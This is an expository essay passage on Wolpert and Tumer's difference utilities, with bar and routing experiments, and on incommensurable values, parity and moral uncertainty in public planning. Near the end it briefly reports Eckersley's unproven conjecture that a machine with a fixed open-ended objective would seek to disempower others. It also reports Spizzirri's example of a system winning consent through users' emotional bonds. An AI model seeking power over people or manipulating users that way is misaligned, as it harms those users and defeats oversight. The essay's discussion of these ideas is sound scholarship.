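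Wolpert and Tumer tested their ideas on a problem that the economist Brian Arthur posed in 1994. In the original version, which *Shedding light on El Farol* describes, 100 customers decide independently whether to go to a bar with 60 seats. If they all expect a quiet evening, they all go and the bar is packed. In Wolpert and Tumer's version, the bar opens on several nights and everyone picks one. A night with x visitors has the value

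x × e^(−x/c),

and G is the sum over all the nights. The value is highest when x equals c, because an empty bar is dull and a packed one is unpleasant. The table uses c = 2 as a small illustration.

| Visitors | Value of the night | Equal share per visitor | Difference utility per visitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.607 | 0.607 | 0.607 |
| 2 | 0.736 | 0.368 | 0.129 |
| 3 | 0.669 | 0.223 | −0.066 |
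| 4 | 0.541 | 0.135 | −0.128 |
| 5 | 0.410 | 0.082 | −0.131 |
| 6 | 0.299 | 0.050 | −0.112 |
| 7 | 0.211 | 0.030 | −0.087 |
| 8 | 0.147 | 0.018 | −0.065 |

Suppose ten people choose between two nights, and each receives an equal share of the value of the night she chooses. Everyone prefers the emptier night, so they split five and five, where G is 0.821. If one person moved, G would rise to 0.840, but her own share would fall from 0.082 to 0.050, so she stays.

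With equal shares, G is the sum of the private utilities, so any change that benefits everyone also raises G. Wolpert and Tumer point out that this isn't enough, because each person in the bar chooses only her own night and has no reason to consider how her choice affects the others. They give the example of rush-hour drivers, who each take the quickest route for themselves and together bring the motorway to a standstill.

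### Factoredness and learnability

Wolpert and Tumer therefore ask for a different property. A system is factored if an agent that changes its action, while the others keep theirs, raises its private utility exactly when it raises G. In symbols, let z and z′ be two histories that differ only in what agent i does and in what follows from it. Then

gᵢ(z) ≥ gᵢ(z′) if and only if G(z) ≥ G(z′),

where gᵢ is the private utility of agent i. The condition has to hold for every agent.

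A factored system is at a Nash equilibrium when no agent can do better by changing only its own action. No such change can raise G either, so the equilibrium is a local peak of G, but it need not be the highest one. The town that had only late shops was stuck at 16 because it needed two new policies at once to reach 21. If separate departments ran the buses, the charge and the shop hours, and each department's private utility were the town's total score, none would have a reason to change its policy first.

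The easiest way to make a system factored is to give every agent G itself as its private utility. But in a large system, an agent can hardly tell how its own action affected G. Suppose a woman moves from a night with four visitors to a night with one, which raises G by 0.257. In the same week, three people who used to stay at home go to the bar on a third night, raising its attendance from two to five, which lowers G by 0.325. If her reward is G, it falls by 0.068, and she wrongly learns that moving was a mistake.

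Wolpert and Tumer call the missing property learnability, and they measure it with a ratio:

learnability = (typical change in an agent's utility when its own action changes) / (typical change when the other agents' actions change).

A company that pays its staff in shares faces the same problem. Wolpert and Tumer note in *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives* that stock options usually work better in small firms, because an employee of a large firm can't see how her work affects the share price.

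A private utility usually can't be both perfectly factored and perfectly learnable. It is perfectly learnable only if it depends solely on the agent's own action. But suppose two agents each pick a positive or negative number, and G is the product. Increasing one number raises G if the other is positive and lowers G if the other is negative, so a private utility that ignores the other agent's choice can't always move in the same direction as G.

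### The difference utility

Wolpert and Tumer's compromise is the difference utility,

Dᵢ(z) = G(z) − G(z with agent i's action replaced by a fixed one).

In the bar example, we can take staying at home as the fixed action. A visitor's difference utility is then the value of the night she attends minus the value that night would have had without her. The last column of the table shows these differences.

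The system is factored because agent i's action doesn't affect the subtracted term, so whatever the agent does, its difference utility changes by exactly as much as G. When the woman moves from the night with four visitors to the night with one, which then has two, her difference utility rises from −0.128 to 0.129, a gain of 0.257, which is also the gain in G. The crowd on the third night no longer misleads her, because that night's value appears in both terms and cancels out.

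They named this the "wonderful life utility" after Frank Capra's film, in which a man sees what his town would have been like if he had never been born. Unlike the film, the calculation leaves everyone else's actions as they were, so the designer needs to know G and what happened, but not how the system would have developed without the agent.

### The bar experiment

In *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999) simulated 168 agents, each choosing which of seven nights to attend a bar. They set c, the ideal attendance per night, to 6, so there were four times as many agents as the ideal total for the week.

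Each agent kept an estimate of its reward for every night. After each week, it moved the estimate for the night it had attended towards the reward it had received. It then picked its next night at random, with better odds for nights with higher estimates, and the choice became less random over time. The researchers compared three rewards, using the same learning program and settings for each and averaging over 50 runs. They also ran a version in which only one night had any value.

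| Reward to each agent | Weeks to reach the best G, all nights valuable | Weeks to reach the best G, one night valuable | World reward at week 2,000 in a typical case, all nights valuable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal share of the night's value | Never | Never | 3.25 |
| G | 6,500 | 1,250 | 6.01 |
| Difference utility | Fewer than 220 | About 250 | 13.05 |

With equal shares, the agents spread evenly over the week, about 24 to a night, and G got worse as they learned. The payoffs made this predictable, so equal shares are a weak baseline. Comparing G with the difference utility is more informative. Both make the system factored or close to it, so the large gap in speed must come mostly from learnability. Using G as the reward worked well in small groups but less well in larger ones, while the difference utility worked about equally well in both.

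Wolpert and Tumer estimated that the difference utility was about 11 times as learnable as G in this bar, although the formula they derived seems to give about 23. Both figures are qualitatively consistent with the results.

The best arrangement for this bar, which can be worked out on paper, puts six agents on each of six nights and the rest on the seventh. The experiment therefore shows that very simple learners can reach a known optimum without instructions. It is less clear how they would do when nobody knows the optimum and G has many local peaks.

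### Routing data through a network

*Using Collective Intelligence to Route Internet Traffic* (Wolpert, Tumer and Frank, 1999) describes a more practical test. Routers commonly send data along whichever path looks quickest for those data. Like the rush-hour drivers' route choices, this method doesn't account for the delay it causes other traffic.

The researchers simulated networks of seven and nine routers under light, medium and heavy traffic, with the goal of minimizing total delay. All routing decisions for data with the same destination shared one difference utility, which was the total delay minus the delay that would remain without those data. Each packet carried a running sum of the extra delay at the routers it passed through. Its destination added up these sums and sent the result back, so no central computer had to collect them.

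The table gives the average delay per packet over 50 runs. The routers with full knowledge knew the recent load on every other router, while the learning routers relied on what they could observe locally.

| Network and traffic | Quickest path, full knowledge | Difference utility, full knowledge | Difference utility, learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven routers, light | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Seven routers, medium | 1.26 | 1.10 | 1.21 |
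| Seven routers, heavy | 2.17 | 1.93 | 2.06 |
| Nine routers, light | 2.13 | 1.92 | 2.05 |
| Nine routers, medium | 4.37 | 3.96 | 4.19 |
| Nine routers, heavy | 6.94 | 6.35 | 6.82 |

When both methods had full knowledge, sending data by the quickest path caused delays about 12.5 per cent longer on average than routing by the difference utility. The learning routers closed roughly 36 per cent of that gap, which the researchers found remarkable because these routers knew so much less. But as a precaution, the researchers had them choose at random between the path they had learned and the path the fully informed quickest-path method would have taken, so part of their performance relied on knowledge they weren't supposed to have. The comparison between the two fully informed methods doesn't have this weakness, so it is better evidence for the difference utility.

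### Choosing the fixed action

The system stays factored whichever fixed action the designer chooses for the subtracted term, but the choice affects how quickly the agents learn. Wolpert and Tumer compared three fixed actions in a later version of the bar experiment, using 60 agents and 20 runs, in *Optimal Reward Functions in Distributed Reinforcement Learning*. The agents had to attend between one and six nights a week, depending on the version.

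The fixed actions were staying at home, attending every night, and a fictional "average" action that spread an agent's visits evenly over the week. For an agent that attends once a week, this means one-seventh of a visit each night. The average action did well in every version. Attending every night did badly except when the agents attended on most nights. As the number of nights increased, performance fell slightly with staying at home and much more when everyone was rewarded with G.

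The average action works well because it is close to what the agent would typically have done, so subtracting it removes more of the noise from other agents. But it requires the agent to know the attendance for the whole week, whereas with staying at home as the fixed action, the agent needs to know the attendance only on the nights it attends.

In theory, it is even better to subtract from G its average over all the actions the agent might have taken, weighted by how likely the agent was to take each one. Wolpert and Tumer call this the aristocrat utility. But an agent given a new utility behaves differently, which changes the probabilities used to calculate that utility.

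### Agents that influence one another

Holding everyone else's actions fixed works well in the bar, where agents affect one another only through the crowds. It can fail badly when some agents follow others. Suppose two followers always go to the bar on the same night as their leader. G is 1 if all three go on Tuesday and 0 if they all go on Monday. The formula for G also gives a value of 3 if the leader goes on Monday and the followers go on Tuesday, although this never happens.

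Take Monday as the leader's fixed action. If the leader chooses Tuesday and the designer replaces only the leader's action, the leader's difference utility is 1 − 3 = −2. Choosing Monday gives 0, so the leader goes on Monday, which is the worse night for G. If the designer also moves the followers in the calculation, Tuesday gives 1 − 0 = 1 and the leader chooses Tuesday.

Wolpert and Tumer simulated a bar like this and chose the values of G so that such mistakes would lower it as much as possible. They began with random guesses about which agents influenced which, and G fell. After 500 weeks, a second program found the two agents whose attendance had most closely matched each agent's own and added them to that agent's calculation. G then rose quickly to its maximum.

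This repair worked because agents in the simulation went out together only when one was following another. Correlation would be a less reliable guide in a real economy. Two airlines may cut flights in the same month because fuel prices rose, although neither influences the other. A government that wanted to reward a firm according to the difference it makes would have to find out which suppliers, customers and neighbours respond to it.

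### An efficient bar can be an unfair one

When ten people choose between two nights, G is highest, at 0.882, if two go on one night and eight on the other. With difference utilities, they also settle on this split. Someone on the crowded night has no reason to switch, because her difference utility is −0.065 and would fall to −0.066 if she became the quiet night's third visitor.

| | Five and five | Two and eight |
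|---|---|---|
| G | 0.821 | 0.882 |
| Share of each person on the quieter night | 0.082 | 0.368 |
| Share of each person on the busier night | 0.082 | 0.018 |

Eight of the ten people lose more than three-quarters of their enjoyment to raise G by about 7 per cent. The original experiment had the same trade-off on a larger scale. At the optimum, 36 agents were spread over six pleasant nights, and the other 132 crowded into the bar on the seventh, 22 times the ideal number.

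The agents did what G required, so this isn't a fault in the learning. Wolpert and Tumer acknowledge that in a factored system, one agent's gain can have "arbitrarily adverse effects on other private utilities". Factoredness guarantees only that these effects don't outweigh the gain as measured by G.

People could make the arrangement fairer by taking turns. If each of the ten spent two weeks in every ten on the quiet night, each would average 0.088 a week, more than the 0.082 they get when they split five and five. But G adds up the weeks regardless of who benefited, so this schedule scores the same as one where the same eight people are always in the crowd. Once the agents have settled, their difference utilities give them no reason to swap.

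### Taxes and mechanism design

When people ignore the harm they do to others, economists have long proposed taxing them by the amount of that harm. In the bar, such a tax turns equal shares into difference utilities. On a night with four visitors, each has a share of 0.135. If one of them had stayed at home, the other three would have had 0.223 each, so her presence lowers their total by 0.263. Her share minus a tax of 0.263 is −0.128, the same as her difference utility.

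Wolpert and Tumer acknowledge this connection for the version in which the fixed action is staying at home. They argue that the conventional technique overlooks learnability, which is why the average action did better in their simulations. This is a fair point about how fast simple programs learn, but it matters less for a driver who can read the congestion charge on a sign before she enters the city.

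A tax also raises money, which a government can use to compensate the people who lose out. Since the total is higher at two and eight than at five and five, the government can leave all ten better off, provided that money can make up for a bad evening. The payments must not depend on which night a person chooses, because that would change the incentives again.

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that designs rules for people who have their own aims and private information. In *A Survey of Collectives*, Tumer and Wolpert describe it as perhaps the closest field to theirs. The main difference is that a designer of machines can write each agent's private utility from scratch. A government must work with the preferences people already have and can only add incentives, such as fines for driving alone in a carpool lane.

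People can also lie about their preferences. In the simulated bar, G depends only on attendance, which anyone can count. If it depended on how much each visitor disliked crowds, a visitor could exaggerate her dislike to raise the tax on everyone else and have the bar to herself. Mechanism designers look for rules under which people gain nothing by lying. In a second-price auction, for example, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, so her own bid affects whether she wins but not the price she pays. If everyone bids honestly, the winner gains the difference between what the object is worth to her and what it is worth to the runner-up, who would have won it without her. This is also how much her participation adds to the object's value to whoever wins it. The two approaches can therefore produce similar payments, but only mechanism design deals with how to learn people's true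 preferences.

### Where G comes from

In all this work, the designer is given G at the start. This is reasonable for a network operator who wants to reduce delays. For a country, Wolpert and Tumer suggest that one could "declare" world utility to be average GDP over time, but they add that an economy contains no world utility of its own, so somebody outside it has to define one. They also observe that an arrangement that is good for one world utility is bad for another, such as its negative. If G leaves out something that matters, difference utilities will direct every agent towards the incomplete goal, and Goodhart's law applies to them as to any other target.

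Tumer and Wolpert write that when nobody provides a G, a designer can construct one from the agents' own utilities, for example by adding them up or taking the utility of the worst-off agent. They don't say how to choose between these.

In the bar example, changing G changes the outcome. Suppose G is the share of the worst-off visitor instead of the sum. When the ten people are split five and five, each has 0.082. If one person moves, the worst-off visitors have only 0.050, so G falls, and so does that person's difference utility. With the same kind of private utility as before, the ten people now stay at five and five.

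## Goals that cannot be fully ranked

A world utility has to rank every pair of outcomes. Suppose a city can afford to restore its old theatre or clean up its lake, but not both. After months of study, the councillors can't say that either project is better. If the two were equally good, a donor's offer to pay for new curtains would make the theatre the better choice. But many councillors would find the choice as hard as before.

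A society may rank neither a theatre nor a lake above the other, even after a small improvement to the theatre. A utility function can't express this. It has to give the theatre a number that is higher than the lake's, lower or the same. If the numbers are the same, any improvement to the theatre puts it ahead. Some philosophers conclude that certain values have no common scale, so no single utility function can represent them.

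### Four reasons for being stuck

| | How the projects compare | Would new curtains settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | One is better or they are equally good, but the council doesn't know which | Perhaps not, since the council may still not know |
| Indifference | They are equally good | Yes, in favour of the theatre |
| Incommensurability | Neither is better, they aren't equally good, and they don't compare in any other way | Not necessarily |
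| Parity | Neither is better and they aren't equally good, but they compare in a fourth way | Not necessarily |

"Incommensurable" sometimes means only that two things lack a common unit. The philosopher Ruth Chang uses it this way in *Hard Choices* and points out that we can often still rank such things. We can't measure a slice of apple pie and a lifetime's achievement in the same units, but the achievement plainly adds more to a person's life. In the table, "incommensurable" has the stronger meaning that two things cannot be ranked.

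The political philosopher Isaiah Berlin argued that basic values such as liberty and equality conflict and have no common measure. However, *Incommensurable Values*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, notes that the existence of several distinct values doesn't by itself prevent comparison. For example, few people would find it hard to judge a law that made millions of people much more equal but slightly reduced liberty by requiring everyone to fill in one extra form. Berlin's claim is most plausible when choosing either value would mean a serious loss of the other.

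The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave a different reason to expect incommensurability. Most people would be indignant if someone offered them a large sum to leave their spouse for a month. Raz thought that refusing to compare companionship with money is part of what it takes to have that kind of relationship. He didn't conclude that companionship is worth more, because then anyone who took the money would be making a mistake. Chang objects that this makes incommensurability depend on which social conventions a person takes part in. Incommensurability of this kind may still matter to a government. If villagers refuse to name a price for their burial ground, an analyst who enters a very high price for them has misunderstood their answer.

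### The small-improvement argument

Raz also compared two successful careers, one as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. His example leads to an argument in four steps:

1. The legal career is neither better nor worse than the musical one.
2. The legal career with a slightly higher salary is better than the original legal career.
3. The better-paid legal career still isn't better than the musical one.
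4. The two original careers therefore aren't equally good. If they were, anything better than the legal career would also be better than the musical one.

Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, uses a taste example to challenge the idea that one career really is better and we just can't tell which. You taste a cup of coffee and a cup of jasmine tea, and neither tastes better to you. A slightly more fragrant tea would taste better than the first tea, but not better than the coffee. Ignorance is an unlikely explanation here, because there seems to be no hidden fact about which drink you find tastier.

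This is convincing for drinks, but a councillor has no such authority over whether the lake would be better for the city. In Chang's other example, which is closer to a public decision, a hiring committee reads everything two philosophers have written, takes advice from around the world, and concludes that neither has shown more talent. Chang says the committee then has positive evidence for its conclusion, so it isn't merely uncertain. But a committee can be wrong about talent more easily than you can be wrong about what tastes good to you.

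She also gives a version that doesn't rely on judging any particular pair. She assumes that one dollar of salary can never turn a legal career from worse than a musical one into better. If the salary starts so low that the legal career is worse and rises until it is better, then at some salary in between it must be neither better nor worse. The two careers can't be equally good at that salary either, because 50 cents less would then make the legal career worse and 50 cents more would make it better, so a difference of one dollar would turn it from worse into better, which the assumption rules out.

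### Whether the gap is only vagueness

The last argument resembles an ancient puzzle about baldness. Losing one hair never seems to make a man bald, yet a man who loses enough hairs ends up bald. Most people blame the vagueness of "bald", which has borderline cases where it is neither true nor false that a man is bald. Espinoza (2008) contends in *The small improvement argument* that the argument about careers fails for a similar reason, because it doesn't distinguish incomparability from vagueness in "better than".

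On this view, the claim that the theatre is better than the lake is indeterminate, whereas Raz would say it is false. The philosopher John Broome went further and argued that vagueness rules out incommensurability. His argument depends on a principle about comparative words, but several philosophers have found counterexamples to that principle. In *Incommensurability and Vagueness*, Rabinowicz also doubts the argument and constructs a formal model in which vagueness and incommensurability can both occur.

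Chang thinks neither side has described the hard cases correctly. She asks whether Mozart or Michelangelo was more creative, and supposes that neither was and that they weren't equally creative. Then she imagines a row of sculptors from Michelangelo down to a hopeless one called Talentlessi, each slightly worse than the one before in a single respect. Mozart is clearly more creative than Talentlessi, so those two are comparable. If such a small difference can't make comparable artists incomparable, Mozart is comparable with every sculptor in the row, including Michelangelo.

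Chang uses the term "parity" for the relation between Mozart and Michelangelo. When one thing is better than another, the difference between them has a size and favours one of them. When two things are equally good, the difference is zero. When they are on a par, the difference is not zero, but it favours neither.

Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, replies that this argument exploits the vagueness of "comparable", just as the puzzle about hair exploits the vagueness of "bald". This is a serious problem because the argument, like the hair puzzle, moves from a clear case to a disputed one in steps that each look harmless. The vagueness view has the advantage of simplicity, since everybody already accepts that words can be vague, but it explains less well why the council keeps agonizing. Chang objects in *Hard Choices* that if the only question were how to sharpen the word "better", the councillors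 could settle it by picking a definition.

### Keeping several functions

A planner can represent a ranking with gaps without settling this dispute. She replaces the single utility function with a set of functions U, and adopts the rule that

x is at least as good as y if and only if u(x) ≥ u(y) for every u in U.

If one function ranks x above y and another ranks y above x, the two options are unranked. Someone who thinks "better" is vague can treat each function as one acceptable way to make the word precise, while someone who believes in incommensurability can treat each as one of the values at stake. Each option has a list of numbers, one from each function, instead of a single number. Rabinowicz mentions this possibility for items that can't share a scale.

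The table applies the rule to the three plans for the river valley.

| Functions in the set | Dam or mixed use | Dam or park | Mixed use or park | Plans that no other plan beats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | Dam | Dam | Park | Dam |
| Sum and product | Unranked | Unranked | Park | Dam and park |
| Sum, product and worst-off group | Unranked | Unranked | Unranked | All three |

Using both the sum and the product, the planner can reject mixed use, because the park beats it on both measures, but she can't rank the dam against the park. Now suppose a better design for the dam gives each group one more point of well-being. Its sum rises from 180 to 183 and its product from 120,000 to 129,381, so it beats the old dam on both measures. But the park's product is still higher, at 170,000, so the improved dam and the park remain unranked. This is the pattern in the small-improvement argument, and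 no single function can produce it. A larger improvement can settle the choice: if each group gains five points, the dam's product reaches 170,625 and the dam beats the park on both measures.

If a planner gives each option a range of numbers and ranks two options only when their ranges don't overlap, they can fail to rank an improved option above the original. If the old dam is worth between 50 and 60 and the improved one between 51 and 61, the ranges overlap and the planner can't say that the improved dam is better. The set of functions avoids this by comparing both dams under one function at a time. Chang argues in *Parity, interval value, and choice* that ranges can't represent parity either.

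Someone still has to choose which functions belong in the set. Adding a function can remove rankings but never create one, and with three rules the planner has no rankings left. If she admits every function that rises when someone gains and nobody loses, only the rankings given by the Pareto principle remain. If she uses a narrower set, such as the functions with the priority parameter γ in the range where the park ranks first, the park is the best plan even though the dam and mixed use stay unranked.

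### Choosing when nothing is best

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sen distinguished two standards for a justified choice. Optimization requires choosing an option that is at least as good as every other. Maximization, in Sen's sense, requires only choosing an option that no other option beats. With the sum and the product, the valley has no optimal plan, but maximization allows the planner to choose either the dam or the park.

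Raz thinks that taking either option is justified if there are good reasons for each and nothing defeats them. Chang thinks this standard is too lenient if the options are truly incomparable. She calls choosing between such options "plumping" and places it outside rational choice, but she thinks a rational choice is possible between options on a par. Raz's standard seems sufficient for a government. The government can tell the anglers what is good about the dam, and nobody can show them that another plan is better. It should admit that it can't tell them why the dam is better than the park.

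A more practical worry is that a series of permitted choices can end in a loss. Suppose the government has approved the improved dam. It can switch to the park, and later from the park to the old dam, because neither pair is ranked. Every group is then one point worse off than under the improved dam. Unlike the stamp collector, who prefers each swap that ruins her, the government doesn't have to make these switches, but its ranking allows them.

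The philosopher Nien-hê Hsieh replies that the reasons for choosing an option often count against abandoning it. A career needs years of commitment to go well, so somebody who keeps changing careers has misunderstood what made each one attractive. Most dams also need years of commitment, so a government that keeps abandoning dam projects makes the same mistake. This reply has less force where little is lost by switching, as when a ministry reallocates a small grant every year.

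Broome's answer covers those cases too. When the government chose the park over the improved dam, it implicitly chose the park over every worse dam. It should therefore refuse the old dam unless it is willing to disown its earlier decision. Chang reaches a similar result by arguing that when two options are on a par, we can commit to one and so create a new reason to stick with it.

A planner could apply Broome's answer by recording the options she has rejected and never accepting anything worse than one of them. This would have stopped the switch to the old dam. The rule works less well across elections, because a new government may sincerely reject its predecessor's choice. The valley then loses a point per group because power changed hands. A complete ranking wouldn't prevent this unless both governments shared it.

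The philosopher Caspar Hare described another puzzle, which arises under risk. Suppose the outcome depends on a fair coin. Under policy X, heads brings the improved dam and tails an improved park. Under policy Y, heads brings the old park and tails the old dam. Both policies give an equal chance of a dam or a park, but only X improves whichever one results. X therefore has the higher expected value under every function in the set, and so ranks above Y. Hare also recommends X, but philosophers remain divided, partly because the two outcomes are unranked however the coin lands, so X's outcome is never better than Y's.

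### Two links have to give

Gaps in a ranking also offer a way out of Arrhenius's impossibility theorems about populations. Eckersley proves that one gap is never enough. Suppose a theorem's conditions place the options w₁ to wₙ in a circle, so that each must be at least as good as the one before and w₁ must be at least as good as wₙ. At least one of these links has to be strict, because otherwise all the options could simply be equally good. No complete ranking can then satisfy all the conditions. Eckersley says that a condition holds "uncertainly" if the ranking leaves its pair of options unranked instead of reversing them. The proof is short:

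1. Assume that the ranking leaves only one pair in the circle unranked, w₁ and wₙ.
2. The other links all hold, so by transitivity wₙ is at least as good as w₁.
3. The pair is therefore ranked after all, which contradicts the assumption.

Combining the total and average views shows how two gaps in the ranking can be enough. The table compares the four populations from the earlier proof under both views, and ranks one above another only where both views give the same order.

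| What the condition requires | Total view | Average view | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality: A at least as good as D | No, 90 million against 282 million | Yes, 90 against 3 | Unranked |
| Dominance Addition: B at least as good as A | Yes, 188 million against 90 million | No, 2 against 90 | Unranked |
| Inequality Aversion: C at least as good as B | Yes, they are equal | Yes, they are equal | Holds |
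| Egalitarian Dominance: D better than C | Yes, 282 million against 188 million | Yes, 3 against 2 | Holds |

The contradiction disappears because the planner no longer ranks A against the other three. Leaving A and B unranked may not even violate Dominance Addition, which strictly requires only that B isn't worse than A. But the planner becomes consistent by having no answer to the question that started the dispute, whether a million excellent lives are better than a vast number of lives barely worth living. Chang makes a related proposal in *How to Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion*, where parity interrupts a long chain of "better than" judgments that would otherwise lead to that conclusion.

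Eckersley also considers a planner or machine that assigns probabilities to rankings, such as a 70 per cent chance that A is better than B. If a theorem has n conditions that form a circle, every complete ranking violates at least one of them. The n probabilities of violation therefore add up to at least 1, so at least one condition must have a probability of 1/n or more of being violated. For Arrhenius's four conditions, that probability is at least 25 per cent, however much evidence the machine collects.

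Eckersley is mainly concerned with machines that make decisions about people's lives, such as medical support systems. A machine that cannot rank two actions could do nothing, ask a human, choose at random, search for a clearly better action, treat the two as equally good, or do research to settle the ranking. Eckersley admits that none of these is ideal. Doing nothing is itself an action, and patients may die while the machine waits. Treating unranked options as equal brings back the small-improvement problem, since adding a trivial benefit to either option would then make it the better choice.

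If the machine has a probability that each action is best, it could take the most probable one when its lead over the runner-up is large enough, and otherwise request supervision. Suppose three treatments have chances of 55, 35 and 10 per cent of being best. If the required lead is 10 points, the machine acts; if it is 30 points, the machine refers the choice to a doctor. Alternatively, it could choose at random among the well-supported actions, giving better odds to the likelier ones, so that the same objective doesn't decide every case. Random choice makes some sense over thousands of small decisions, but much less for a single large one, such as whether to build a dam. Neither rule accounts for the size of the possible gains and losses, so either could select a treatment with a 55 per cent chance of being slightly better than the alternatives and a 45 per cent chance of being far worse.

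Eckersley also conjectures that a powerful machine with an open-ended objective and no uncertainty about it will almost always try to disempower others, because they might get in its way. A machine with uncertain objectives would do so only if others probably threatened a wide range of goals. Eckersley proves neither claim. The second, more hopeful claim seems doubtful, because money and power could still help a machine that is uncertain between two goals to achieve either one.

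### Whether several objectives only postpone the weighing

Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, argues that methods like these don't escape the problem that Berlin raised. A machine with several objectives can keep a list of options that no other option beats, but it eventually has to act on one of them. Spizzirri thinks that using hidden weights to choose brings back the common scale, breaking the tie arbitrarily gives up the claim to follow human values, and leaving the decision to a human is impractical for a machine that makes a great many decisions. Kloumann and Tygert (2020), in *An optimizable scalar objective value cannot be objective*, had similarly argued that when nobody can gain without someone else losing, choosing among the remaining options means answering the question of fairness that the method was supposed to settle.

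The objection is correct that a set of functions doesn't determine the final choice, but the set can still narrow the options first. In the valley, it eliminates mixed use and leaves the government to decide how much weight to give the anglers' low score. A government that picks the park hasn't adopted a particular weight, since many different weights would support that choice, and it may choose differently in the next valley.

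A content-moderation system, Spizzirri's example, is different because it repeatedly weighs free expression against safety. If it removes similar posts in similar circumstances, an outsider could infer its weights, as economists infer a government's weights from its taxes. Spizzirri's first point is therefore strong for systems that make the same decision many times.

The second point depends on how good the remaining options are. If Raz and Sen are right, a random choice between the dam and the park is justified, since no other plan beats either. But with all three rules in the set, the planner can't exclude anything, and a random choice among all three plans would have little to do with anyone's values. As for human judgment, a parliament can easily debate a dam that it builds once in a generation, but it couldn't review a million posts a day.

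Spizzirri also treats Berlin's pluralism as established, although philosophers still disagree about whether the apparent gaps in ranking are incommensurability, parity or vagueness. Spizzirri's broader thesis is that a specification becomes a trap when it stops changing in response to what it governs. For instance, a system trained to obtain "consent" may come to win approval through the emotional bond it has built with its users, which its designers' definition didn't cover. Revising the definition every year is an improvement, but in Spizzirri's view each revision is fixed until the next. As with Helbing's worry about a changing world, how much this matters depends on whether the revisions come fast enough.

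### Spreading credence over moral theories

Another approach assumes that the choice between the sum and the product has a right answer, but that the planner doesn't know it. She gives each moral theory a credence, her probability that the theory is correct, and chooses the option with the highest expected value across the theories. Unlike Eckersley's voting margins, this method accounts for how much is at stake under each theory.

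To add values from different theories, she needs to know how a point on one theory's scale compares with a point on another's. In the valley, the dam leads the park by 5 on the sum, and the park leads the dam by 50,000 on the product. If she uses these numbers unadjusted, she opens the park even if she is 99.9 per cent sure that the sum is correct. That is absurd, because the lead on the product is larger only because the product multiplies three numbers together. The table shows, for three possible scales, how sure of the sum she must be to build the dam.

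| Scale | Credence in the sum needed to build the dam |
|---|---|
| The numbers as they stand | More than 99.99% |
| Each theory's best plan at 1 and its worst at 0 | More than 83% |
| The equal level of well-being that would be just as good | More than 78% |

Putting each theory's best plan at 1 and its worst at 0 treats the theories evenly, but it makes the result depend on irrelevant plans. Suppose the planner has a credence of 85 per cent in the sum, so she builds the dam. Somebody then proposes a fourth plan that leaves every group at 15, which every group considers the worst of the four. The new plan extends both scales and raises the credence required to build the dam to 89 per cent, so she opens the park instead. The third scale avoids this problem, but only because the sum and the product both measure well-being. It doesn't work for a theory that forbids flooding a village whatever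 the benefits, because such a theory provides no measure of well-being.

Eckersley sees the same difficulty in any fixed exchange rate between total and average well-being. The countries of 9 million people at 60 and 11 million at 52 differ by 32 million in total well-being and by 8 in average, so they tie if one point of average counts as much as 4 million points of total. If both populations are ten times larger, the totals differ by 320 million and the averages still by 8. The average now hardly affects the outcome, although the planner has not changed her mind. Eckersley adds that a "parliament" in which moral theories vote has a version of this problem.

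Expected value also produces a complete ranking, so Arrhenius's theorems apply to it. A planner who splits her credence between the total and average views will still break one of the four conditions, and which one depends on the scales she chose.

She can combine the two approaches by treating each defensible scale as one function in a set. If her credence in the sum is 60 per cent, the park ranks higher on all three scales in the table, so she doesn't need to know which scale is right. At 80 per cent, the dam ranks higher on the last scale and the park on the other two, so the plans are unranked again unless she can defend one scale over the others.

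## Whether a formula may settle contested goals in public decisions

A planner who can't defend one scale over the others still has to decide about the dam. She could publish a formula and choose the option that scores highest. People who would have chosen different weights may ask what right she has to use hers. Others may object to using a formula to decide the valley's future, whoever writes it.

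### The weights behind a decision

Supporters of formulas point out that governments make trade-offs whether or not anyone writes them down. Suppose a highway authority builds a barrier at a level crossing in a wealthy suburb, at a cost of $10 million for each death it expects to prevent, but refuses to build one where farm workers cross, which would cost $2 million per death prevented. If preventing deaths is all the barriers do, the first decision implies that a life is worth at least $10 million and the second that it is worth less than $2 million, so the decisions are inconsistent. If the authority spent the suburb's $10 million on crossings like the farm workers', it would expect to prevent five deaths instead of one.

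Consistency is worth most to people who have little influence of their own. The suburb may have got its barrier because its residents know a councillor. The farm workers don't know one, but if the authority published a value for preventing a death, a journalist or a judge could ask why it had ignored its own figure.

US agencies already publish the value they place on preventing a death. According to OMB's *Circular A-4* (2023), the White House budget office's guidance on evaluating regulations, they typically used $10 million to $12 million in 2022. They estimate the figure from what people will pay for small reductions in risk, and they use the same one for rich and poor. Anyone who thinks it is too low can propose another. A decision is much harder to challenge if officials say only that they have balanced safety against cost. Frisch hoped for the same effect when he wanted parties to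 admit their trade-offs.

A decision doesn't always show what weight a government places on competing goals. The authority may have refused the second barrier because it was about to close the crossing. A single decision is also compatible with many weights, so a government that prefers the park to the dam could have any priority parameter above about 0.24. If its ranking is a partial order that leaves the two plans unranked, it has no weight between them to reveal. But a long series of decisions can be inconsistent on any reasonable interpretation, and the people who lose from the inconsistency will find it hard to prove without a stated weight.

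### Hidden choices and frozen compromises

In *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments*, Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum (2023) argue that people make value judgments at every stage of an optimization, from listing the options to measuring the results. One of their examples is a program that helps allocate health services to 200 million Americans a year. Its designers trained it to predict patients' future costs instead of their needs. Black patients had historically had less access to care, which lowered their predicted costs, so the program recommended extra help for fewer of them. The choice to predict costs looked purely technical, but it gave Black patients' health less weight without anyone having to decide that it should.

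The same case supports publishing formulas. The researchers who found the bias could trace its source because, unusually, they had access to the program's objective function.

Laufer and colleagues add that people can make almost any decision look optimal after the fact. For example, a minister who wants a motorway can choose to compare it only with doing nothing and to count only drivers' time. Even if her arithmetic is correct, it gives the people who will live beside the motorway no reason to accept it. Outsiders also can't tell from the model alone whether she left out noise by mistake or on purpose.

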